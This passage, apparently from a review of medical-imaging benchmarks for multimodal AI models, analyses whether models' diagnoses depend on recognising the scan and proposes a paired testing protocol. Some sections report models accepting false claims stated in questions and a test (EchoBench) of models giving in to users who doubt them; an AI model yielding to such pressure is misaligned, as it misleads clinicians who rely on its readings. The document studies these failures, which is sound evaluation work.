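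Matching the answers image by image would replace this range with a single figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 234 correct diagnoses, so if it got the lesion wrong in half of them, the 95% interval for that figure would be about 44% to 56%. The matching would also show how much less accurate its diagnoses are when it misses the lesion, and whether the same images are suspect in all three formats. The questions and code are public, so another team could rerun the models and match the answers.

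### A high score on joint questions

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, use a very similar joint prompt that asks for the modality, the abnormal organ, the lesion and the diagnosis, with four options for each. They tested 14 models on their benchmark of 42,432 images, about 86% of which are CTs and the rest MRIs.

The benchmark also has single questions in helpful, neutral and misleading wordings. For example, one question asks which coloured box contains the fluid around the heart, and the misleading version adds, "It seems to be blue?" when the fluid is in a different box.

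GPT-5.2-thinking had the highest joint score, 90.2%, but averaged only 49.9% on lesion questions. That average combines eight results:

| Lesion task | Helpful | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an abnormality | 88.4% | 44.2% | 27.1% |
| Recognising a lesion | 82.7% | 59.2% | 33.1% |
| Choosing the right coloured box | 34.1% | not tested | 30.2% |

The two scores must be measuring different things. The joint score includes its own lesion question, and a model that failed half of those questions couldn't have reached 90.2%. Comparing the scores therefore doesn't show that the model gets the diagnosis right without recognising the lesion.

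The misleading wordings explain little of the difference, because the two neutral results average only 51.7%. The easy modality question doesn't explain much either. If the joint score is an average over the four questions and the model got every modality right, it still averaged 86.9% on the other three.

The tasks differ more. Choosing the right coloured box requires the model to locate the lesion, which the joint prompt doesn't require. Guessing among three boxes would score 33%, so GPT-5.2-thinking did no better than chance whichever wording it got. The task also changes within the abnormality question, where the helpful and misleading versions ask whether there is a lesion in a marked area and the neutral version asks which of four organs the lesion is in.

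The joint prompt probably also makes the questions easier. Most combinations of the organ, lesion and diagnosis options don't make medical sense, so a model that reasons well could find the right one with little help from the image. This would explain why Hulu-Med-14B, a medical model, had the best lesion score, 68.6%, but only 63.1% on the joint questions. Ma and colleagues say that the joint questions need strong language understanding and reasoning. Running the joint prompts without the images would show how much of the 90.2% depends on the text.

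The two scores are therefore not comparable, and the 40-point gap between them doesn't measure how many of the model's diagnoses are right by accident.

A tendency to say yes could also explain the gap between the helpful and misleading wordings, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that models follow the prompt instead of the visual evidence. On yes/no questions that suggest an answer, a model that always said yes would show the same kind of gap and average 50%. GPT-5.2-thinking scored 88.4% with the helpful wording and 27.1% with the misleading one, and its average of 57.8% is not far above 50%. It may therefore tend to say yes even when the wording isn't misleading.

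### Right under every option order

Whichever format a tester uses, a single answer may be right by luck. In *CaseScope* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each multiple-choice question several times. They tested 28 open models and four proprietary ones on 436 pathology teaching cases, each with at least two microscope images of diseased tissue. The diagnosis question has ten options, including diseases that doctors often confuse with the right one. The researchers asked it ten times, moving the options so that each took every position once, and gave credit only if the model was right all ten times.

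| Model | Average of single passes | Right under all ten orders | Same answer under all ten, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.4% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.0% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.3% | 31.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the best open model | 50.6% | 17.9% | 21.6% |

The proprietary models scored between 57.3% and 78.3% on a single pass, but between 31.9% and 61.7% when they had to be right under all ten orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never pass this test, and one that always chose the same letter would fail because it would be right in exactly one of the ten orders. LLaVA-Med, which chose option A 54% of the time, fell from 13.1% to zero.

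But lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall. With ten options, the know-or-guess formula assumes one lucky answer for every nine wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was wrong 21.7% of the time, so luck should account for about 2.4 points, but its score fell by 16.6. A preference for certain letters can't explain the rest, because the model chose all ten letters about equally often. More likely, it often couldn't separate the right disease from a similar one, and its answer then depended on the order of the options. When the options included a classic look-alike, 33% to 45% of the proprietary models' wrong answers were look-alikes, compared with the 15% expected if the errors had been spread evenly.

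The ten-order test is also very strict. If a model answered a question correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get that question right in all ten orders only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The ten-order score therefore understates the model's ability, and it's best to report it alongside the average score from single passes. The researchers also tested doctors on 120 of the cases, and attending pathologists averaged 86.3%. But the doctors answered each question only once, so we don't know how far their scores would fall under the ten-order test.

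Repeating a question with the options reordered removes unstable answers, but it doesn't catch shortcuts that work in any order. A model that always picks the longest option will pass, because moving an option doesn't change its length. Stable answers can also be wrong, as in the 9.4% of cases where GPT-5.6-sol gave the same wrong diagnosis under all ten orders.

Zhang and colleagues also asked recognition questions about 195 of the cases. For each, the models judged four statements about what the tissue looks like, two true and two false. The proprietary models judged 83.2% to 93.2% of the statements correctly with the images, but also 63.7% to 83.0% without them. Putting all four statements in the same prompt may be one reason they did so well without the images. The true statements fit together because they describe the same disease, whereas the false ones describe features of other diseases.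 For a malignant breast tumour, for instance, both true statements mention clefts in the tissue and neither false one does. Asking about each statement in a separate session would remove this clue.

These statements and the diagnosis questions are about the same cases, as with the linked questions in *DrVD-Bench*, but the published averages don't show how often a model chose the right diagnosis and misjudged what the tissue looks like.

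### A recommended protocol

These results favour separate sessions for the main test, with the other formats as extras. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Start a new session for every question, with the same image, the same general instructions and no memory of earlier sessions. Zhang and colleagues do this with a single message and no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message). Keep the model version and settings the same for both questions in a pair.

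2. Rotate the answer options so that each one appears in every position once. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, found that the position of the right answer could change a model's accuracy on medical image questions by up to 10 percentage points. Asking again in the same order is less useful, particularly at temperature zero, a setting at which the model nearly always repeats its first answer.

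3. With four options, ask each question four times. A model that guesses afresh each time will be right in all four orders only 0.4% of the time. For 1,000 images and two questions, this takes 8,000 sessions. If that is too expensive, use fewer images before giving up the rotation.

4. Sort the answers to each question into always right, always wrong and mixed. The most suspect diagnoses are those that are right in every order while the recognition answer is wrong in every order. A mixed recognition answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the scan and been swayed by the order of the options. Report the ordinary single-pass results as well, so that other people can compare them with earlier studies.

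5. Count refusals separately. If a model diagnoses the stroke but declines to name the scan type, it hasn't contradicted itself. If 15 of the 40 suspect diagnoses in the invented case with 1,000 scans came with a refusal instead of a wrong modality, leaving them out would raise the consistency rate from 93.3% to 95.7%. Give the number of refusals for each question, because a model that refuses the hard cases will otherwise look better than it is.

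6. Decide in advance how to turn replies into answers. Zhang and colleagues first apply fixed rules, which accept an option mentioned in a long reply only if the model clearly commits to it. A language model then reads the replies that the rules can't handle. Have a person check a sample of replies without knowing the right answers. A score far below chance is a warning sign. Patho-R1-3B, a small pathology model, judged only 12.1% of the statements about tissue correctly, where guessing would score 50%, probably because many of its replies were not in the required format.

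7. Allow enough room for reasoning, and record how often the model runs out. Qwen3.5-9B reached its limit before answering in 34.7% of its replies, and the researchers had to tell it to stop and choose. Mark these answers, since they may be less reliable than the rest. When Wang and colleagues had experts sort 70 errors by cause, they kept failures of response or scoring apart from failures to understand the image. A reply that was cut short belongs in the first group.

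8. If joint prompts or conversations are of interest, run them afterwards on the same images, with the same wording and the same number of options. Run the joint prompt without the image too. In a conversation, ask the recognition question first for half of the images and the diagnosis question first for the other half. Don't react to the model's answers along the way. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of whether medical models give in to users, deliberately tells a model that its answer is completely wrong and asks it to reconsider. Even a mild "Are you sure?" after the modality question could change the answer, and the tester would then be measuring how the model responds to doubt.

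## What paired and graded tests of medical models have found

Few published tests pair each diagnosis with a recognition answer about the same image, but several come close. The largest of these is ProbMed, whose final version Yan and colleagues published in 2025. It asks about modality, organ and disease for the same images. Newer models have replaced all twelve it tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, so its scores are now mainly useful for learning how to read this kind of test.

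### True questions and false counterparts

ProbMed's 6,303 images come from two collections. Yan and colleagues took 4,543 X-rays, CTs and MRIs from figures in biomedical papers and had GPT-4 extract the abnormalities and their positions from the captions. The other 1,760 are chest X-rays, about half of them healthy. For these, the positions came from boxes that mark the abnormalities.

A program turned this information into 57,132 yes/no questions, about nine per image. They run from modality to position, much like the clinician's order of reading. For a brain CT with a lesion in the right temporal lobe, the questions go roughly like this:

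| Category | True question | False counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Is this a CT scan? | Is this an MRI? |
| Organ | Does this show a brain? | Does this show an abdomen? |
| Abnormality | Does this brain CT show anything abnormal? | None |
| Condition | Does this brain CT show an expansive lesion? | Does this brain CT show calcification? |
| Position | Is the lesion in the right temporal lobe? | Is the lesion in the right thalamus? |

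A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The abnormality question is unpaired, so random guessing would yield 50% on it but only 25% on the paired modality and organ questions. Two medical experts checked 1,090 of the questions and judged 97.79% of them accurate.

From the third category on, the questions name both the scan and the organ, so a model's failure on the modality question gives less reason to doubt its answers about disease than it would with neutral wording.

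### How a score falls below chance

When each question whose answer is yes is paired with one whose answer is no, a model that always says yes gets one question in each pair right. It scores 50% on single questions, the same as random guessing. If both answers must be right to score a pair, it scores zero, while random guessing would score 25%.

LLaVA-v1, an early general model, averaged 50.05% accuracy on single questions about position in chest X-rays and 0.11% on pairs.

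These two figures also reveal how often a model gives the same answer to both halves of a pair. Let A be the accuracy on single questions and P the accuracy on pairs. A pair with two right answers counts fully towards A, and a pair with one right answer counts half, so

share of pairs with exactly one right answer = 2 × (A − P)

Each pair has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer twice. LLaVA-v1 did this on 99.9% of the pairs. GPT-4o averaged 59.95% on the same questions and 21.81% on pairs, so it gave the same answer twice on about 76% of pairs, assuming it never refused. Random guessing would average 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs, so GPT-4o did better than chance on the first measure but worse on the second. A model that gets some information from the image can therefore still score below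 25% on pairs if it leans heavily towards one answer.

Yan and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro did worse than random guessing on the specialised questions, but that depends on the baseline. They put random guessing at 35.67% for condition and 36.48% for position. The condition figure should be above 25%, because a healthy image comes with a single false question instead of a pair. The position questions all come in pairs, however, so coin tosses would score 25%. GPT-4o scored about the same on position (24.06%), and GPT-4V's 35.19% on condition is only half a point below the 35.67% baseline. It would be safer to say that these models did no better than guessing.

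Switching from single questions to pairs lowered the models' overall scores by 27.78 points on average, but some of that drop is expected because a model has to answer both questions in a pair correctly. GPT-4o answered 76.31% of single questions correctly. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 58% of pairs right (0.7631²), compared with the 55.60% it actually got.

### CheXagent and GPT-4o

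The most interesting contrast in ProbMed is between GPT-4o and CheXagent, a model that its developers trained only on chest X-rays:

| | Modality | Organ | Abnormality | Condition | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 37.25% | 33.75% | 73.31% | 28.52% | 7.48% |
| GPT-4o | 97.03% | 68.13% | 61.79% | 29.30% | 24.06% |
| Random baseline in the paper | 25.00% | 25.00% | 50.00% | 35.67% | 36.48% |

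(An earlier preprint gives GPT-4o 97.42% on modality.)

CheXagent was the best of the twelve models at detecting abnormalities, yet it failed most of the modality pairs. This is weak evidence that it diagnoses scans correctly without recognising them, because the two scores come from different mixtures of images. Chest X-rays make up about half of the images behind the modality score and 1,948 of the 2,251 behind the abnormality score. CheXagent's abnormality score therefore mostly reflects the one kind of image it was built for. On brain MRIs, it got none of the modality pairs right, and its abnormality score was 50%, which is chance.

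On chest X-rays alone, CheXagent scored 53.68% on modality and 76.59% on abnormality, compared with 97.97% and 62.01% for GPT-4o. The mismatch is smaller but still there. In this case, the averages alone prove that some answers fall in the suspect cell. If 76.59% of the X-rays have a right abnormality answer and only 53.68% have a right modality pair, at least 22.91% must have the first without the second. That is at least 30% of CheXagent's right answers about abnormality. (The calculation assumes that CheXagent's modality score was the same on the X-rays with an abnormality question as on all the chest X-rays.)

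This is less alarming given how CheXagent failed. It averaged 76.84% on single modality questions about chest X-rays, so by the formula above it gave the same answer to both questions in 46.32% of the pairs. Those were all the pairs it failed, so it never answered no to X-ray and yes to another modality. When it failed, it might answer yes to both "Is this an X-ray?" and "Is this an MRI?", which suggests trouble with the questions at least as much as with the image.

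A model can also learn to tell abnormal X-rays from healthy ones without knowing which disease they show. The condition questions, which name a finding, are closer to a diagnosis. CheXagent had the best score on these for chest X-rays too, but at 42.75% it was only five points above the paper's random baseline. So CheXagent detects something real in chest X-rays but handles questions about scan types badly, and its scores are weak evidence of diagnoses that are right by accident.

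GPT-4o has the opposite profile. It nearly always named the modality but was not much better than chance at detecting abnormalities. The wording of the benchmark's organ questions probably explains part of its low organ score of 68.13%. GPT-4o got 97.34% of the organ pairs right on brain MRIs but only 62.98% on chest X-rays, where it gave the same answer to both questions in nearly all the pairs it failed. ProbMed's organs are the abdomen, brain, chest and spine, and which of these a scan shows is much more debatable for a chest X-ray than for a brain MRI. A chest X-ray shows much of the spine and usually the top of the abdomen, so a model can reasonably say it shows a spine, even though the benchmark counts this as wrong.

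### Conditioning in the other direction

Yan and colleagues also calculated how accurately GPT-4V and Gemini Pro answered later questions on only the images where the model had answered the earlier ones correctly. GPT-4V's accuracy on abnormality questions was 53.30% overall and 66.06% on images where it had got both the modality and the organ right. Gemini Pro's was 60.29% overall and 67.05% on the images where it had done the same.

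These are reverse rates, not consistency rates. The ProbMed calculation drops every image on which recognition failed, including all those with suspect diagnoses. It can show at which step a model tends to go wrong, but not how many right answers about disease came without recognition. Anyone with the models' individual answers could calculate the consistency rate from them.

The same analysis found that Gemini Pro had accepted the false position in 76.68% of the position pairs it got wrong, which fits a tendency to answer yes. On conditions, GPT-4V denied a real finding slightly more often (51.69% of its errors) than it accepted a false one (42.12%).

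One row of this table shouldn't be used, because the four figures for GPT-4V on position are identical, to two decimal places, to the four for Gemini Pro on condition. The duplication appears in both the preprint and the published version and is almost certainly a copying error.

### Doctors grading the explanations

Another way to find accidental diagnoses is to have the model explain its answer and ask doctors to check the explanation. Jin and colleagues, whose physicians found flaws in GPT-4V's descriptions of quiz images, had the model do three things for each of the 207 questions: describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the quiz's official answer and explanation for reference.

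GPT-4V answered 169 of the questions correctly, and the physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the explanation for 60 of these, or 35.5%. Most of the flaws were in the description of the image:

| Part of the explanation | Flawed, among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
| Any of the three | 35.5% |

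The true rate could be higher than 35.5%. Across specialties, physicians who scored better on the quiz tended to find more flaws (rank correlation 0.917), so the weaker graders may have missed some. But nobody graded the explanations of doctors who answered the same questions correctly. Some of those would have flaws too, and without that comparison it is hard to know how bad the model's rate is.

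Grading can catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for. On one question, GPT-4V described three CT images when there were two, and few testers would think to ask "How many images are there?" in a paired check. Grading can also catch bad reasoning from correct observations. In a case about pupils that respond to near objects but not to light, GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, a different condition with the same sign. A recognition question about the pupils wouldn't have revealed this, because GPT-4V could have described them correctly.

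A paired check catches mistakes that don't appear in the explanation. If a model refers to the stroke patient's MRI only as "the image", a grader can't tell that it would have called the scan a CT. An explanation can also sound right without being based on the image. GPT-4V had the question and all five options in its prompt when it wrote its description, so it could have picked a disease from the text and then described what that disease usually looks like. A paired check in separate sessions makes this harder because it asks the recognition question without the clinical history. It is also much cheaper to repeat on a new model, since it doesn't need nine physicians.

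Later studies applied similar grading to newer models, using Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025), two radiologists rated answers on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. The most accurate of the eight models, o3, got 72% of the 233 questions right with the images and 67% without them.

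*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) extends this to models from late 2025. It cites earlier results in which GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, from 2023, scored only 45%, and radiologists gave it lower ratings when the images were added because it made so many elementary errors. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, received few low ratings for its description of the image findings, which the study takes as a sign that the model relied more on the image than on the question's wording. GPT-5.1 still gained no significant accuracy from the images. Expert grading used to find mostly elementary errors, but it now separates models that use the images well from models that hardly need them.

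### Checking the image before the diagnosis

Khan and colleagues built the MedObvious benchmark around the first stage of a clinician's reading, and it doesn't ask for a diagnosis. The model gets a grid of four or nine images and has to find the one that doesn't belong, or answer that they all do. The odd one out might be an MRI among X-rays, an upside-down scan or an image of another body part. In 705 of the 1,880 tasks, all the images belong.

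The best of the 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. The averages hide a more serious problem, which appears when the results are split by whether the grid has an odd one out:

| | Odd one out present | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
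| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported a fault in nearly every grid, whether or not there was one. ProbMed's pairs expose the same kind of tendency, and a benchmark without normal grids would have rewarded it. A hospital that used such a model to screen scans before diagnosis would get constant false alarms.

Results also depended heavily on the question format, so a test that used only one format could have made either model look good or bad at the same skill. When told the position of the odd image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right description of it from a list 75.3% of the time but produced one itself only 29.7% of the time. MedGemma-1.5-4B found the odd image 86.1% of the time when asked an open question but only 23.6% of the time with multiple choice.

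The models may still be able to tell an X-ray from an MRI despite these results. Comparing nine images and reporting that nothing is wrong is harder than naming the modality of one, and many of the faults are unrelated to modality. The models are also small or fast versions, or older ones like GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested something closer to modality recognition. Their benchmark, from November 2026, has 1,000 questions about CTs, MRIs, chest X-rays, pathology images and ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). In 250 of them, the question belongs to a different kind of image from the one the model gets, and the model has to notice. The ten models averaged 64.8% on these mismatches, but hardly any single model was near that figure:

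| Model | Mismatched image | Ordinary question | False claim in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 64.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.8% | 62.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.6% | 64.8% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86.0% | 51.2% | 21.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.4% | 51.2% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 4.4% | 22.8% | 2.8% |

The strongest models almost never missed a mismatch, but the weak ones lowered the average to 64.8%. That average therefore isn't evidence that current models often fail to recognise the modality. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model tested, dates from 2024.

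More worryingly, the last column shows that even the best model resisted a false clinical claim only 38.0% of the time when the question stated it outright. A model can correctly identify the type of image and still accept a false statement about what it shows. This is a good reason to keep any hint of the diagnosis out of the recognition question in a paired check.

### Medical training and the one-answer habit

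LLaVA-Med and the smaller MedGemma did worse than general models of the same size in Cao and Peng's test, even though their developers had trained them on medical material. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared both with the general models they came from, LLaVA and Gemma, on four yes/no tasks: brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, skin cancer, and breast cancer under the microscope. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and the researchers worded the question six ways.

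Medical training helped in some cases and hurt in others. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the diseased images that it identifies. On brain tumours, MedGemma scored 83% and Gemma 70%, but LLaVA-Med scored 25% and LLaVA 66%. On skin cancer and breast cancer, most models were close to guessing.

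LLaVA-Med's results for pneumonia are the clearest case of habit in any of these studies. It got exactly 50% right with every wording. The F1 scores reveal what it was doing:

| Wording | Right | F1 | What LLaVA-Med must have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "Pneumonia" or "No pneumonia" (both orders) | 50% | 0% | No pneumonia, for all 100 X-rays |
| "Is this image normal?" | 50% | 67% | Abnormal, for all 100 |
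| "Is this image abnormal?" | 50% | 67% | Abnormal, for all 100 |
| "Does this image contain pneumonia?" (with or without a list of signs) | 50% | 67% | Pneumonia, for all 100 |

An F1 of zero means that the model found no pneumonia, so its 50 right answers must be the 50 healthy X-rays. An F1 of 67% with half the answers right means that it called every X-ray diseased, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. So the wording determined whether the model diagnosed pneumonia in every patient or in none, and the X-rays made no difference. With any of these wordings, the 50 correct answers would have been right by accident.

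MedGemma did not give the same answer for every X-ray, but reversing the order of the two options raised its score on the same images from 56% to 75%.

McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether the models had recognised more than their answers suggested. They had each model describe the image freely and gave only the description to GPT-5.1, which classified the disease as present or absent. This raised the F1 scores of Gemma and MedGemma by about ten points at most for pneumonia, and it hardly helped for breast cancer. Some descriptions apparently contained evidence that the model failed to use when it answered the question directly. A tester who asks only for the diagnosis would miss this failure, which is the reverse of a diagnosis without recognition.

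### Modality is no longer the weak point

The strongest general models nearly always name the modality of a standard radiology image correctly. The scores in *DrVD-Bench* and in Salbas and Buyuktoka's study already suggested this, and two studies from 2026 add evidence from more models.

Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLM-Bench*, asked 20 models about brain CTs and MRIs of patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or other conditions, and of healthy people. A single prompt asked for the diagnosis, its subtype, the modality, the MRI sequence and the plane (the direction of the slice). These are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, where 1 is perfect:

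| Model | Modality | Plane | MRI sequence | Diagnosis | Subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.781 | 0.573 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.806 | 0.541 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.811 | 0.480 | 0.299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.588 | 0.376 | 0.174 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.142 | 0.243 | 0.041 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.951 | 0.497 | 0.250 | 0.398 | 0.074 |

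The scores in the diagnosis column are lower than plain accuracy would be, because the average gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain accuracy, which counts every image equally, was 0.748.

A model's modality score is almost no guide to how well it diagnoses. MedGemma 1 27B was perfect on modality and plane but had the lowest diagnosis score in the table, while MedGemma 1.5 4B did worse on both recognition tasks and better on diagnosis. The models differ much more clearly on the sequence question.

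In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 198 exam and quiz questions with X-rays, CTs, MRIs, ultrasounds or nuclear medicine scans. Two radiologists read each model's reasoning and marked whether the model correctly identified the modality, the anatomy, the lesion and the lesion's location.

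All five models scored 99% to 100% on modality and anatomy, though they may have inferred some of these answers from the question's text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.4% on lesions, significantly better than GPT-5.2 and two of the others. Oddly, it scored higher on the lesion's location (95.5%), so at least 14 of its answers must have located the lesion correctly without properly identifying it.

No model misidentified the modality of more than two of the 198 images, but even Gemini 3 Pro missed 23 lesions. The lesion question would therefore be more useful in a paired check.

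Other kinds of recognition are also still difficult. Ozden, Colak and colleagues, in *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, tested models on naming anatomical structures in radiographic images. With their reasoning modes on, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85.7% right, ChatGPT-5 77.6% and Grok 4 49.5%. A model can therefore identify an image as a chest X-ray and still misname a structure in it.

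Even naming the organ is hard on a microscope slide, where there is no outline of the body to go by. In *DALPHIN* (2026), expert pathologists scored about 20% higher than Gemini at this, 24% higher than the pathology model PathChat, and more than twice as high as GPT. (These are relative differences, not percentage points.)

In the November 2026 pathology test by Zhang and colleagues, the four proprietary models gave the exact name of the disease in 30.3% to 60.6% of cases when they had no options to choose from. They got the disease's behaviour wrong in 14.2% to 26.1% of cases, for example by treating a benign tumour as malignant. Behaviour may therefore be another question that is still hard enough to test models with. The exact diagnosis usually implies the behaviour, so a tester could ask for both in separate sessions and look for contradictions.

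## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the image

Even if the model correctly answers "acute ischaemic stroke" and "MRI" for the stroke patient's scan, it may have recognised the MRI from the dark band of the skull and inferred the stroke from the irregular heartbeat in the patient's history. The diagnosis would then depend on neither the scan type nor the bright patch.

Scoring more pairs doesn't rule this out, because it only shows whether the two answers tend to be right on the same scans, and blurred scans can produce that pattern too. To find out what the diagnosis depends on, the tester has to change one thing, keep the question the same and see whether the diagnosis changes. The tester can swap the whole scan, hide the part that shows the disease, or tell the model what kind of scan it is.

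### Consistent answers without the image

Testers often take it as a good sign when a model gives the same answer however they word the question. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, March 2026) examined whether such answers depend on the image. The study put yes/no questions about chest X-rays to five versions of two medical models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad. Three versions had extra training to make them answer reworded questions consistently. The questions came from MIMIC-CXR (98 questions, about half with the answer yes) and PadChest (861 questions, 81% with the answer yes).

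They call an answer consistent if it is the same for the original question and every rewording, and image-reliant if it changes when they remove the image. An answer that is consistent but not image-reliant is "Dangerous". More than half of the answers were Dangerous in seven of the ten tests:

| Model | Dangerous, MIMIC-CXR | Dangerous, PadChest | PadChest accuracy with images | PadChest accuracy without images |
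|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 25.5% | 9.1% | 42.3% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | 58.2% | 53.8% | 71.7% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | 78.6% | 60.7% | 41.5% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 65.4% | 98.5% | 82.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, retrained | 56.4% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 96% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the accuracy the paper gives for each group of answers. If a yes/no answer changes when the image is removed, exactly one of the two answers is right.

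That column makes the PadChest results hard to interpret. MedGemma-4B was right 98% of the time without the images, so the wording of the questions must nearly reveal the answers. A radiologist who read every X-ray perfectly would agree with those no-image answers 98% of the time, and the measure would class nearly all of their answers as Dangerous. The label "Ideal", for consistent answers that do change, is also misleading here. Only 6.2% of MedGemma-4B's Ideal answers were right, because adding the image usually changed a right answer to a wrong one.

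LLaVA-Rad gave the same answer with and without the image on 99% of the PadChest questions, although only 82% of its answers without the image were correct. A model that read every image correctly would have changed the other 18%.

On MIMIC-CXR, a perfect reader would agree with its own no-image answers about half the time, if the wording of the questions doesn't hint at the answers. The fully retrained MedGemma-4B agreed with its no-image answers 78.6% of the time (95% interval 69% to 86%), which is clearly more than half. The partly retrained version agreed 58.2% of the time (48% to 67%), which may not be meaningfully different from half.

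Sadanandan and Behzadan also found that the models with the most consistent answers gave the most answers classed as Dangerous. This follows partly from the definition, since an inconsistent answer can't be Dangerous. It is fairer to compare the share of all MIMIC-CXR answers that stayed the same without the image, whether or not they were consistent. That share rose from 55% for the original MedGemma-4B to 65% with five layers retrained and 81% with all layers retrained. But retraining LLaVA-Rad lowered it from 79% to 68%. So training a model for consistency can make it depend less on the image, but doesn't always.

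Removing the image is a weak test for yes/no questions because the model's default answer may match the image by chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced each image with five random ones. Dangerous answers stayed the same 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and collection, compared with 26% to 77% for Ideal answers.

### Swapping the scan

When the tester swaps the scan, a grounded model should change its diagnosis if the new scan shows a different disease and keep it if the new scan shows the same disease in another patient.

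For the stroke patient, the most useful replacement is a CT with a bright patch in the same part of the brain, because a bright patch on CT usually means a bleed. A model that has learned to link any bright patch with ischaemic stroke will still give that diagnosis, while one that takes the scan type into account will switch to a bleed, even if it can't name the scan type.

The main weakness of a swap is that it changes more than the disease. The new scan comes from another patient and perhaps another scanner, and it may show a tube or an old injury. If the answer changes, any of these could be the reason.

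Lotfinia and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in their June 2026 audit of chest X-ray models by making two swaps for each of 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. One replacement X-ray had the same label as the original, meaning that the finding was present in both or absent from both. The other had the opposite label. They calculated three measures from the questions that a model had originally answered correctly:

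- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of answers that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100% − UAR). It measures how much more often answers change when the finding changes than when only the patient does.

A perfect reader would score 100% on all three. A model that ignores the image would score 100% on UAR and zero on the other two.

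| System | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (no language) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |

(The SSP can differ slightly from the formula because it covers only questions that the system answered under both swaps.)

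Mistral-Small-4-119B's results show why the same-label swap is necessary. The model changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, and 13.6% when it came from a different patient with the same label. Something in the image other than the finding affected its answers. With only opposite-label swaps, the model would have seemed partly able to read the X-ray.

The first four systems in the table use the image, though they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. This doesn't mean they ignored the image half the time, because on a yes/no question, keeping the answer after an opposite-label swap is the same as getting the new X-ray wrong. A model that uses the image but often misreads it will also have a low OFR. Gemma-4-26B's SSP of 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65% on the replacement X-rays, which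 is poor but well above chance.

The systems also used the image more for some findings than for others. They changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), but three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung).

To keep the view from affecting the result, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 680 questions where all three X-rays were taken from the same direction. The SSPs of the four image-using systems were lower, at 16.1 to 33.5, but still clearly positive. All the systems also behaved the same way on 1,380 questions from another hospital's collection.

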